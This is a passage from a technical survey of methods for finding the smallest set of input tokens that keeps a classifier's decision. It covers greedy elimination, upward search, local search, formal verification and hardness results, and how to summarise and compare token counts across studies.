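The error can be much larger than a factor of three. Suppose one token in a 512-token input is enough alone, and the other 511 are enough only if all of them are present. With the same probabilities as above, the first round returns 511 tokens when one would be enough. Finding out whether real classifiers behave like this requires comparing greedy sets with true minimums on inputs short enough for the true minimums to be computed.

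### The cost, and ways to reduce it

The first step takes n model runs, the second n − 1, and so on down to one:

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

A sentence pair of 24 tokens needs 300 runs, and a text of 512 tokens needs 131,328. One round of elimination on the 200 clinical studies that Zhou and colleagues tested, with about 400 tokens each, would take more than 16 million runs. A second round takes nearly as many runs as the first if the first set was small.

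The runs within a step are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once, but the 512 steps must run in order. Running in parallel reduces the running time but not the total computation. With attention blocking, software can also skip the masked tokens while keeping the position numbers of the others, so the average run processes about 341 of the 512 tokens.

Masking tokens in batches also reduces the number of runs, from 131,328 to 16,640 with batches of eight. But one batch can remove both "superb" and "wonderful", the same mistake that leave-one-out scores lead to. A sensible compromise is to mask in batches while many tokens remain and singly at the end. Going from 512 tokens to 64 in batches of eight, and then one at a time, takes 18,432 runs. If the final set has no more than 64 tokens, the proof of irreducibility still holds, because it relies only on the single-token steps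 near the end.

Gradients reduce the computation further. The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input value, and one evaluation gives an estimate of every token's importance. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) combines gradients with batches in a method called Batched Gradient SIS (for "sufficient input subset"). With n features and k of them masked per step, it finds a set in about n/k gradient evaluations, or 32 for 512 tokens masked 16 at a time. The method was meant for large photographs, where the exact version is impractical because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 1.26 billion runs.

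The sets from this shortcut are still sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the exact procedure because a slope describes the effect of a small change, and masking a token is a large one. Slopes can also be close to zero for every token when the model fits its data well, which is called saturation. The shortcut also doesn't test every single-token removal, so its sets may not be irreducible. Running the exact elimination on just the returned set fixes this, and takes 210 runs for a set of 20 tokens.

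### Building the set upward instead

One can also start with every token masked and restore them one at a time. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) do this for models that predict the next word or translate a sentence. At each step, they try restoring each token that is still masked and keep the one that most raises the probability of the model's original output. They stop once that output is again the most probable.

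The upward search takes far less computation if the sufficient set is small. Finding m tokens among n takes nm − m(m − 1)/2 runs, so finding five tokens out of 512 takes 2,550 runs instead of 131,328, and each run processes at most five tokens. In the four-token example, the upward search tries each token alone, finds that a gives 0.60, and stops with the smallest sufficient set.

The upward search has trouble with tokens that work only in combination. Suppose that x alone gives 0.45, while y and z give 0.30 each. Together y and z give 0.90, but x with either of them gives only 0.48, and all three give 0.95. The upward search takes x first, then y or z, and then has to add the third. It ends with three tokens although y and z are enough, so it can return a set that is not irreducible. Greedy elimination masks x first and finds the pair. Carter and colleagues chose elimination because it always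 scores a token in the presence of the others that remain.

Vafa and colleagues object that methods which remove tokens are inefficient and do not aim for sufficient sets. The efficiency objection is fair, but the algorithm of Carter and colleagues returns sufficient sets by construction. The upward search also makes its early choices on nearly empty inputs, where an ordinary model is least reliable. Vafa and colleagues address this with a form of mask training.

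In their experiments, greedy search came closer to the true minimum than the worst cases suggest. They gave GPT-2 prompts in which the next word depends on an earlier one, such as the capital of a country already mentioned, with an irrelevant sentence in between. For 40 prompts, they searched exhaustively for the smallest sufficient set. The greedy sets were on average 1.2 times as large as the minimum. Sets built from one-shot rankings, which score all tokens once and add them in that order, were 2.6 to 7.4 times as large.

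In the translation experiment, rankings based on attention weights put a good token first about as often as greedy search did. The top token in the best of these rankings matched a human word alignment in 66 percent of cases, against 64 percent for greedy search. But the complete sets from that ranking averaged 10.7 source words, against 4.9 for greedy search. So a single ranking can put the most relevant token first and still be a poor way to build a sufficient set.

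These results are for generating words, and the sources contain no direct comparison of upward search and elimination on a classifier. Running both and keeping the smaller set would take little extra computation. When the set has five tokens, the upward search adds about 2 percent to the computation needed to eliminate 512 tokens.

### Greedy elimination against one-shot rankings

Carter and colleagues tested their method on beer reviews, using recurrent networks (a design older than the transformer) that predict the ratings for aroma, appearance and palate. They extracted sets for strongly positive and strongly negative predictions, which for aroma meant predictions of at least 0.85 and at most 0.45, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

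They compared stepwise masking with three methods that rank the words only once. LIME runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the text, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the linear model's weights as scores. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. The third method ranks words by their leave-one-out scores. For each ranking, they added words from the top until the set met the same threshold, so all four methods return sufficient sets and differ only in length.

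| Method | Aroma, median (longest) | Appearance, median (longest) | Palate, median (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy elimination | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
| Leave-one-out ranking | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

The figures are percentages of the review's text. Greedy elimination has the lowest median for every rating, and the gap is widest in the worst cases. For at least one review, 98.2 percent of the text had to be restored in LIME's order to recover the appearance prediction, while no greedy set for that rating exceeded 10.6 percent. If a ranking places an indispensable word near the bottom, every word above it must be included too.

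When Carter and colleagues instead took only as many top words from each ranking as the greedy set contained, the predictions often fell far short of the threshold.

The leave-one-out ranking does surprisingly well. Its median sets are 15 to 31 percent longer than the greedy ones, and for palate its longest set is shorter than the longest greedy set. It needs only one run per word, plus the runs for rebuilding. Rescoring after each step thus gave a moderate improvement in these reviews. The leave-one-out ranking may be good enough for a rough count over many long texts, if redundancy of the kind found in *One Fact, Many Places* is rare in them.

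### Greedy elimination against other searches

A ranking is a weak baseline because it selects tokens without testing combinations of them. Hase and colleagues compared methods that do test combinations. They allowed a total of 1,000 forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and backward passes (which compute gradients) for each explanation. They used six text classification datasets, 500 test inputs from each, and BERT models trained with ten random seeds.

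Their task differs slightly from finding the smallest sufficient set. They fixed the share of tokens to keep, from 5 to 50 percent, and looked for the set that preserved the most confidence. A method that does this well should also be good at finding small sufficient sets, because one can keep fewer and fewer tokens until the label changes.

The best method was *parallel local search*, one of those the paper introduced. It makes ten runs, each starting from a random set of the required size. At each step, a run proposes a nearby set that it has not tried before, usually by swapping one kept token for a masked one, and moves there only if the confidence improves. Each run gets 100 of the 1,000 passes, whereas random search uses all 1,000 on unrelated random sets.

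The table gives the sufficiency loss for mask-trained models, in percentage points of confidence. Lower is better.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 | 32.91 | 15.38 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 | 9.05 | −2.51 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.92 | −2.98 | −12.69 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | 0.39 | 4.99 | −1.24 | −3.66 |
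| MultiRC | −5.90 | 4.66 | −5.97 | −9.77 |
| SST-2 | 5.92 | – | 2.70 | 2.68 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Excluding SST-2, LIME did worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons across standard and mask-trained models. Anchors, an established method that searches for small sets of words that keep the label when the other words vary, did worse than random search on every dataset, as did two gradient-guided searches.

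Random search can be effective on short inputs because there are few combinations of tokens to try. An SNLI sentence pair has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5 percent means keeping two, and there are only 276 possible pairs. With 1,000 passes, random draws will hit nearly all of them. A document in Evidence Inference has about 480 tokens, and 5 percent of those can be chosen in more than 10^41 ways. The local search has its biggest lead on this dataset, at 7.64 points.

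On the short SST-2 sentences, random search and local search performed almost equally well, and local search matched the true optimum. Local search's advantage over random search shrank with only 250 passes per set. In 24 comparisons, local search was significantly better seven times and worse once. These comparisons include a second measure, the confidence lost when the chosen tokens are masked.

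The comparison did not include greedy elimination, so these results don't show whether it would beat random search. With a budget of 1,000 passes, it could only have finished on inputs of up to 44 tokens, which covers SNLI and SST-2. A document of 482 tokens takes 116,403 passes. But one elimination run produces a set of every size, whereas the searches need a new budget for each size. One could also combine greedy elimination with local search by starting the search from the greedy set and trying to swap or drop tokens.

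A 2025 comparison by Bassan and colleagues does include the algorithm of Carter and colleagues. They ran it on BERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDB) and for SNLI, alongside Anchors and their own method, *sufficient subset training*. The last of these trains a classifier with a second output that marks a sufficient set of tokens for each prediction. During training, the model processes each input twice, once in full and once with only the marked tokens. The loss penalizes wrong labels, changes of label on the masked input, and large sets.

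| Dataset and method | Tokens kept | Agreement with the rest masked | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 22.42 |
| IMDB, greedy elimination | 22.57% | 97.89% | 14.9 |
| IMDB, sufficient subset training | 28.96% | 98.05% | about 0.001 |
| SNLI, Anchors | 10% | 40.24% | 94.78 |
| SNLI, greedy elimination | 12.74% | 49.29% | 23.13 |
| SNLI, sufficient subset training | 39% | 95.88% | about 0.001 |

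On IMDB, greedy elimination found smaller sets than the specially trained model, with almost the same agreement, but it was slower. On SNLI, the greedy sets preserved the label only about half the time when the MASK symbol replaced the other tokens. If the search and the check used the same replacement and a threshold that guarantees the label, the sets should always preserve it, so Bassan and colleagues probably used different settings for the two. Their digit-image models show a similar gap, with the greedy sets keeping the label in only 46.1 percent of cases when zeros replaced the other pixels.

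Like mask training, sufficient subset training produces a different model from the one in use. It also doubles the computation needed for training. Accuracy with the MASK symbol, however, fell by less than one point on both datasets.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

The NP-completeness result of Bassan and colleagues makes it unlikely that any algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set quickly. They also proved that, for networks with the common ReLU activation function (which sets negative values to zero), even approximating the smallest set is hard with one fixed replacement. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a set guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size.

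If the smallest set has at least one token, a method that simply returns the whole input of n tokens gives a set at most n times too large. According to the theorem, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that for every network and every input, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Any fast method must therefore have bad cases, as greedy elimination does when it returns 511 tokens instead of one.

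*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar result for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation of the smallest set for these models, even with a single replacement.

These theorems describe the worst case, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly determine how long practical heuristics take. The factor of 1.2 for GPT-2 and the perfect score of local search on short film-review sentences are a better guide to ordinary inputs, but both come from cases small enough for an exhaustive search. A text of 512 tokens is too long for such a search to measure how far a greedy set is from the minimum, so the size of the greedy set is only an upper bound on the number of tokens the model needs.

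### Sets that come with a proof

A separate line of research uses a stricter definition of sufficiency. With a fixed replacement, a set of positions only has to preserve the label for one way of filling the other positions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) requires the label to stay the same for every way of filling them within a given range, and checks this with a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs.

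This definition simplifies the search. If a set of features guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, adding a feature to the set cannot break the guarantee, because it only leaves fewer cases to consider. The dips that force greedy elimination to run to the end therefore cannot occur. One can go through the features once, releasing each one if the verifier proves that the label is still guaranteed and keeping it otherwise. The result is minimal in a stronger sense than irreducibility, because no smaller subset of it is sufficient. It may not be the smallest sufficient set, since checking the features in a different order can produce a different result.

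Checking even one set is a hard computational problem. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set under this definition is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. In 2025, they described such explanations as common for decision trees, linear models and small neural networks, which excludes classifiers of BERT's size.

One way around this is to restrict the model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* deals with networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. In such a model, the most that a feature can push the output toward another label doesn't depend on the other features, so one can sort the features by this amount and keep those with the largest until the rest can't change the label. But an additive model cannot represent "never dull", where the meaning depends on the combination of words. Research on general networks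 continues with *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *FAME* (2026), short for "formal abstract minimal explanation".

When a proof of sufficiency lets the other features move only slightly from their real values, those features keep most of their information. A very small set can then be provably sufficient even though the model would fail with nothing else to go on. Conversely, with a set found by masking, the label may change when an attack slightly alters the other features. Bassan and colleagues took greedily chosen sets of pixels for image classifiers, held those pixels fixed, and let an attack alter all the others by up to 0.12. The label stayed the same in 98.08 percent of cases for handwritten digits, but only 77.32 percent for ImageNet photographs.

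## Turning the elimination into a number of tokens

Greedy elimination gives every input its own sufficient set. To say how many tokens a classifier needs, we have to reduce thousands of these sets to one number, and the usual ways of doing this give different answers. "The model needs four tokens" can mean that the average set size is four, that a typical input needs four, or that four are enough for most inputs.

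### One input, an average, or a budget

Let c(x), the token count for input x, be the size of the smallest sufficient set that the elimination finds over all its rounds. It depends on both the threshold and the replacement. SNLI has three labels, so a label can win with a probability of 0.4. A set that preserves the predicted label may therefore miss a threshold of 0.5, so counts at that threshold tend to be higher than counts that only require the label to stay the same.

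The mean and the median summarise c(x) over a dataset. One can also fix k, the number of tokens that each input may keep, and measure the agreement:

A(k) = share of inputs with c(x) ≤ k

The *budget* is the smallest k at which A(k) reaches a chosen target, such as 95 percent.

Suppose that five inputs need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 tokens.

| Tokens allowed per input | Decisions kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
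| 2 | 60% |
| 3 to 12 | 80% |
| 13 | 100% |

The mean is 4 tokens and the median is 2. A budget of 3 keeps 80 percent of the decisions, and keeping all of them takes 13. Raising the budget from 3 to the mean of 4 keeps no additional decisions. If the last input needed 103 tokens instead of 13, the mean would rise to 22, but the median would still be 2 and a budget of 3 would still keep 80 percent of the decisions.

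The right figure depends on the purpose. An engineer who batches the shortened inputs at equal length has to give each of the five inputs 13 tokens, or 65 in total, to keep every decision. If each input can have its own length, 20 tokens in total are enough. The median is more useful for describing how the model handles a typical text. The curve A(k) contains all of these figures, so publishing it is the best choice.

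The curve allows each input *at most* k tokens because requiring exactly k could make agreement fall as k grows. In the earlier example of "not bad, superb", the classifier keeps its label with "superb" alone and with all three words, but not with any two of them. With exactly k tokens, agreement on this review would be lost at k = 2 and return at k = 3. Studies that keep a fixed percentage of every input can show the same kind of dip.

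Zeros from inputs that get the default label also distort the averages. Adding two such inputs to the five lowers the mean from 4 to 2.9 and the median from 2 to 1. This could matter a lot for a safety filter. If the filter labels a fully masked message "harmless", then every message it lets through has a count of zero, and only the flagged messages provide information about how many tokens it needs.

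### How accuracy can mislead

A budget based on accuracy can differ widely from one based on agreement. Suppose the five inputs have two possible labels, and the classifier is right on the first four and wrong on the one that needs 13 tokens, so its accuracy is 80 percent. With a budget of 2, the input that needs three tokens changes from right to wrong and the last one changes from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 80 percent, although two of the five labels have changed. With a budget of 3, only the last label changes, and accuracy rises to 100 percent.

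If each elimination stops before the predicted label changes, accuracy stays the same by construction and so provides no information. If a paper reports removing 80 percent of the tokens this way without losing accuracy, the 80 percent is its only finding.

The same applies to other outputs. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a 1,749-character worked example in a prompt that tells language models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used *delta debugging*, a software-testing technique that tries deleting large chunks first, then smaller ones when no large chunk can be removed. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the original formulas for two test requests, and did so again when they repeated the test. Because the search required the output to stay the same, its result is the amount of text that could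 be deleted.

On average, six models at two randomness settings could do without 65.3 percent of the characters in the worked example. The share ranged from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B, which needed 1,077 characters, to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, which needed 222. These models generate text rather than labels, and the search used a single worked example. The acceptance rule does not guarantee that the shortened example works for other requests.

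Accuracy can even rise above the original if the true label is used to choose which tokens to eliminate. The classifier might label "a superb waste of film" positive when the true label is negative. An elimination that keeps the probability of "negative" as high as possible will mask "superb" early, and the classifier may then label the remaining words correctly. Repeating this for every misclassified input could bring accuracy close to 100 percent, but only because the procedure uses the true labels. The search should therefore try to preserve the model's own label for the full input.

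But a rise in accuracy does not prove that the true labels leaked into the search. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) tests an image classifier that uses square patches of each picture as tokens, and scores each patch by its closeness to the summary token. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70 percent of the picture, did not reduce accuracy and raised it by up to 1.2 percent. Masking the lowest-scoring 70 percent reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. The highest-scoring patches were mostly background, so for this classifier the patches closest to the summary token were less relevant, although *FlowCut* treats closeness as a sign of relevance.

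### Counts and percentages

If a classifier needs two tokens from a 10-token review and two from a 500-token review, the count is the same but the percentages are 20 and 0.4. The average of the two percentages is 10.2, while the four needed tokens are only 0.8 percent of the 510 tokens in total. If a study reports only one of these figures, the same classifier can appear to need few tokens or many, depending on which figure it is.

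The same number of tokens can be a much larger share of the text in one dataset than in another. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) gives average lengths of 27.8 tokens for STS-B, a sentence similarity dataset, and 53.2 for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Sixteen tokens are 58 percent of an average text in STS-B and 30 percent in MRPC. The paper puts the average share over both datasets at 53.9 percent, which is above the midpoint of 58 and 30, presumably because sixteen tokens are nearly all of a short text.

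The same paper also reports an average performance of 84.9 when its method uses four tokens to update the weights during fine-tuning, and 88.8 when it uses 64. The model still reads the whole input, so these figures do not show that four tokens are enough for a decision.

Plotting c(x) against input length helps decide whether to report a count or a percentage. If the points lie along a flat line, the model needs roughly the same number of tokens at every length, and the count is the better summary. If c(x) grows in proportion to length, the percentage is better. The choice makes no difference when all inputs have the same length, as with the 32 codes per picture in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*.

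Percentages also depend on the unit. Alfageeh and colleagues count characters, while most classifier studies count words or word pieces. A long, rare word may count as one word, four word pieces or twelve characters, so the same surviving text can give a different percentage in each unit.

### Several sufficient sets in one input

The classifier can use more tokens than the count c(x). If three separate pairs of words are each sufficient, at least six words carry evidence for the decision, but c(x) is still 2. The number of rounds that return a set measures this redundancy.

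For most of their beer reviews, Carter and colleagues found one or two sufficient sets for the aroma rating, and they show one review with three. They also studied 422 classifiers, each predicting whether a different protein binds to a stretch of 101 DNA letters. For each protein, they looked only at the sequences with the highest 10 percent of predictions, and most of these had only one sufficient set. For the protein MAFF, the most common sets contained 10 to 12 letters, about a tenth of the input, and resembled the pattern that biologists already knew it binds to.

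The number of sets also depends on how the model combines evidence. Carter and colleagues consider a model that outputs the minimum of several functions, each computed from its own group of tokens. The output is high only when every group is present, so the method returns all the groups as one large set. If the model outputs the maximum instead, the method returns each group as a separate set. The same six tokens can therefore appear as one set of six under the minimum or as three sets of two under the maximum.

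The number of rounds is a lower bound on the number of sufficient sets, because sets from different rounds cannot share tokens. For example, if any two of the words "bright", "funny" and "moving" are enough, there are three sufficient pairs. The first round masks one pair and leaves only one word, so the method stops with a single set.

Several methods report just one set. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to image classifiers. In their example, a model has eight units and needs units 2 and 4 for its prediction. The search masks units 5 to 8 together and discards them because the prediction doesn't change. Masking either half of the remaining four does change it, so the search tests single units and discards 1 and then 3. Testing large chunks can save many model runs, but the worst-case number of runs still grows with the square of the number of units.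 The final set is irreducible, but Khadka and colleagues point out that other irreducible sets may exist.

Their units are also not quite input tokens. For classifiers that cut a picture into patches, they mask the patch vectors just before the last transformer block and always keep the summary token. By then, the earlier layers have mixed information from all over the picture into each vector, so even if three patch vectors are sufficient at this stage, three patches of the original picture might not be.

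### The random-mask curve

The token count needs a baseline, because a classifier may keep its label under almost any mask. The natural baseline is the *random-mask curve*, which plots agreement against the share of tokens kept when those tokens are chosen at random. The curve should use the same replacement as the elimination and average over several random masks per input.

The curve depends on redundancy more than on the smallest count. Suppose each token stays in place with probability q, an input has r sufficient sets of m tokens each with no token in common, and the decision survives whenever at least one of these sets is complete. The chance that a given set is complete is q^m, so the decision survives with probability

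1 − (1 − q^m)^r

If a random half of the tokens is kept, an input with one sufficient pair keeps its label 25 percent of the time. An input with five separate sufficient pairs keeps its label 76 percent of the time, although c(x) is 2 in both cases. With ten words that are each sufficient alone, the label survives 99.9 percent of the time. The formula ignores overlap between sufficient sets and the fact that extra tokens can sometimes change the label, but it explains why a random half of a long, repetitive text is often enough.

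A small count is therefore most informative when compared with this curve. If greedy elimination keeps 95 percent of the decisions with 5 percent of the tokens while random masks need 60 percent, the choice of tokens matters a lot. If random masks need only 10 percent, the text is so redundant that the elimination adds little. Inputs with the default label should again be kept separate, because random masking rarely changes their label, so they raise the whole curve.

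### Pruned reasoning chains

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied greedy elimination to the text that language models write before they answer. They had a stronger "teacher" model solve problems step by step, deleted tokens from its reasoning one at a time, and trained a weaker "student" model on what was left. The teachers were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the students were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024.

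At each step, the procedure deletes the token whose removal leaves the objective highest. By default, the objective is the log-probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer together, so the procedure can keep a token because the text after it would be improbable without it, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Another version uses the log-probability of the answer given the question and the remaining reasoning.

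Both objectives depend on the correct answer. This is less risky than usual because Singh and Hakkani-Tür sampled ten solutions per problem and used only those that reached the correct answer, so the teacher's answer and the true one were the same for every chain they pruned. But this selection excludes problems the teacher never solved, so the results describe only successful reasoning.

Students trained on chains shortened by greedy pruning were more accurate than students trained on chains cut to the same length by importance scores learned from GPT-4, by attention, by how predictable each token was, or at random. This held at every length on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and greedy pruning also did best on harder mathematics and on questions from many subjects. Accuracy fell gradually as the chains got shorter, with no sharp threshold below which the remaining tokens were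 no longer enough.

This design differs from a count on a plain classifier. The tokens come from the model's own reasoning rather than from its input, and deleting them leaves no gaps. The researchers choose in advance what share to keep, so the elimination produces a ranking and a shortened chain rather than a number of tokens needed. The students learn from the shortened text and then write their own reasoning in the test, so their accuracy shows how useful the remaining tokens are for teaching, not whether the teacher would give the same answer without the others.

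The study does offer modern evidence that a token's importance depends on which tokens have already been deleted, since rankings from the full chain predicted later deletions less well than rankings updated at each stage. The objective also affected which tokens survived. The default version kept digits, operators and equations far more often than random deletion would, and removed pronouns early. The answer-only version kept most kinds of token at rates closer to those of random deletion, and the students were less accurate. A count of needed reasoning tokens would therefore have to be reported with its objective, just as a count for a classifier has to be reported with its threshold.

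Singh and Hakkani-Tür also trained a small network to predict the deletion scores from the teacher's attention weights. After training on 200 problems, its predictions for 1,000 others had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. Using these predictions could greatly reduce the computation needed for pruning, but it does not guarantee small sufficient sets, as the attention rankings in the translation experiment of Vafa and colleagues showed.

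### Shortened prompts

*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an ordinary classification test, because one of its tasks is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers deleted 20, 40 or 50 percent of the tokens and gave the rest, in the original order, to language models with no special training for shortened text. A separate BERT model, fine-tuned for the task, scored all the tokens once, using one of two attribution methods, GlobEnc or DecompX, so the tokens were not eliminated step by step. The language model under test played no part in choosing the tokens.

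The table shows accuracy for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. With complete prompts, it got 95.7 percent of the film reviews and 96.1 percent of the GSM8K problems right.

| Tokens left in place | 80% kept | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top tokens by GlobEnc | 95.6 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Film reviews, top tokens by DecompX | 84.2 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Film reviews, random tokens | 95.1 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
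| Arithmetic, top tokens by GlobEnc | 72.4 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Arithmetic, top tokens by DecompX | 85.0 | 67.9 | 53.3 |
| Arithmetic, random tokens | 37.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |

Half of the tokens are nearly enough for film reviews, far from enough for arithmetic, and somewhere in between for questions about everyday situations. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 88.0 percent of the everyday questions correctly with complete prompts, 82.7 percent with the half of the tokens that GlobEnc ranked highest, and 71.3 percent with a random half.

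On film reviews, o3-mini was much less accurate with the tokens that DecompX ranked highest than with random ones. At half length, the highest-ranked tokens gave 64.1 percent accuracy, slightly below the 69.6 percent for the lowest-ranked tokens. This shows that a ranking made for one model can be a poor guide to another, so we can't infer from the drop to 64.1 percent how many tokens o3-mini needs. In general, the accuracy with a chosen set of tokens is only a lower bound on the accuracy with the best set of that size.

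For arithmetic, the random-mask curve gives a rough estimate of the number of indispensable tokens. If every problem had four tokens that all had to stay unmasked, and o3-mini otherwise performed as usual, random masking would give accuracies of 39, 12 and 6 percent. The measured values are 37.3, 10.3 and 5.8. The model is crude, and the close fit is probably partly chance, since problems surely differ in how many tokens they need. A second set of random masks gave 38.1, 11.4 and only 1.1 percent. But it makes sense that a problem with several numbers has a few tokens that nothing else in the text can replace.

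Raiyan and colleagues take the good results on shortened reviews, summaries and everyday questions as a sign that the models may have seen the test data in training (contamination). That may be part of the explanation, but redundancy alone seems enough to explain the results on film reviews, because long reviews tend to express their verdict many times. Testing the models on reviews written after their training would help to separate the two explanations.

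The study reports accuracy but not agreement, so agreement can only be bounded. o3-mini's error rate on film reviews rose from 4.3 to 6.8 percent when it was given only the half of the tokens that GlobEnc scored highest. The share of labels that changed is 2.5 percent if all the original errors remained and 11.1 percent if none did. Agreement is therefore between 88.9 and 97.5 percent, and 95 percent agreement could require more or less than half of the tokens.

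### Fine-tuned classifiers and reward models

Bassan and colleagues (2025) applied greedy elimination to fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The percentages they measured work out to about 116 tokens for an IMDB review that fills the 512-token limit, and about three for a 24-token SNLI pair. Three is close to the one or two words to which Feng and colleagues (2018) often reduced inputs. But it is too low when the other tokens are replaced with MASK, because the SNLI sets often failed to keep the label with that replacement.

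The IMDB average of 22.57 percent is almost six times the 3.9 percent that Carter and colleagues reported for beer aroma, but this doesn't show that BERT needs more of its input than the older recurrent networks. The IMDB figure is a mean and the beer figure a median, so a few reviews with very large sets could account for much of the gap. The texts, replacements and criteria also differ.

In the models that Bassan and colleagues trained to mark their own sufficient sets, the size of the set depended strongly on what filled the other positions. On IMDB, the sets averaged 28.96 percent of the tokens when the MASK symbol replaced the rest, and 49.7 percent when random tokens did. On SNLI, the figures were 39 and 53.69 percent. Random words can push the prediction towards another label, so the model plausibly needs more of the original tokens to keep its prediction.

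However, some of the text sets near 50 percent may reflect a weak penalty on large sets rather than a need for half the words. The strength of this penalty is adjustable, and in an experiment with handwritten digits, the sets grew to 50 percent of the input as the penalty approached zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the default cutoff, which selects an arbitrary half of the input when training barely changes the part of the model that the cutoff is applied to.

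For the digits themselves, the order was reversed. The marked sets averaged 23.69 percent of the 784 pixels (about 186) when zeros replaced the others, but only 0.65 percent (about 5) when random values did. The task and type of network were the same in both cases. Bassan and colleagues think the fixed zeros produce inputs further from the training data.

Unfinished searches are another source of error. Anchors exceeded its ten-minute limit on 20.05 percent of the IMDB reviews and 3.6 percent of the SNLI pairs. Averaging only the finished inputs would leave out those whose searches took longest, which may well be the ones that need the most tokens. The share of unfinished inputs should therefore be reported with the token count.

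For *reward models*, which score the answers of other models during training, it is not obvious what counts as a decision. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, study models that score each step of a solution. They define a token's influence as the change in this score when the padding token replaces it, which is the leave-one-out score with a reward instead of a probability. To avoid running the model once per token, they estimate all the influences at once from gradients. They then divide the reward among the tokens according to the sizes of these influences, so that training can give more credit to the tokens that mattered.

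These shares cannot serve as a count. They always add up to 1 within each step, and two interchangeable tokens may both get almost nothing. A count would need repeated masking and, because the score has no label to check against, a criterion for when the remaining tokens are enough. The criterion could be that the reward stays above a threshold, or that the better of two answers still scores higher after masking. The second is closer to how training often uses rewards, but it would give a count for a pair of answers rather than for a single input.

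## Checking whether the surviving tokens are a reason for the decision

A classifier can keep its label when only two tokens remain, even if no person would accept those tokens as a reason for it. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 with *input reduction*, a method closely related to greedy elimination. It repeatedly deletes the least important word and joins the remaining words, stopping when any further deletion would change the prediction. They estimated importance from gradients, which picked the same words as trying every deletion. To find shorter remainders, they added a beam search that follows up to five partly reduced versions at once.

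### What input reduction left behind

All three of their tasks have two-part inputs, and they shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a model marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. For both, they shortened the question. In SNLI, they shortened the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) and left the first (the premise) intact. The models process text with recurrent networks.

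SQuAD questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words, VQA questions to 2.30, and SNLI hypotheses to 1.50. In SQuAD, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The model still marked the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing". The model still labelled it a contradiction of the premise, although the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street.

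Feng and colleagues then tested people on 200 examples per task that the models had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered using the full inputs, and another used only the surviving tokens. Workers also chose between the surviving tokens and a random selection of the same number of tokens from the input.

| Task | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, remainder | Choices for the remainder over a random cut |
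|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers, and the other accuracies are percentages. The models got all of these inputs right both before and after shortening, because the search kept only reductions that left the prediction unchanged. Except in VQA, people showed little preference for these shortened inputs over randomly shortened ones.

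For SNLI, one or two words next to an intact premise still helped people somewhat in choosing the label, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the remainders lack the information to support any label. If the remainders contained no information about the label, how often people chose each answer would not depend on the true label, and the accuracies for the three labels would add up to about 100. They add up to 141, compared with 208 for the full sentences.

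### Where the question stops making sense

In one SQuAD paragraph, two football teams prepare for a match, the Panthers at a San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model answered correctly at every step, with separate confidences for the start and end of its answer.

| Question | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
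| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
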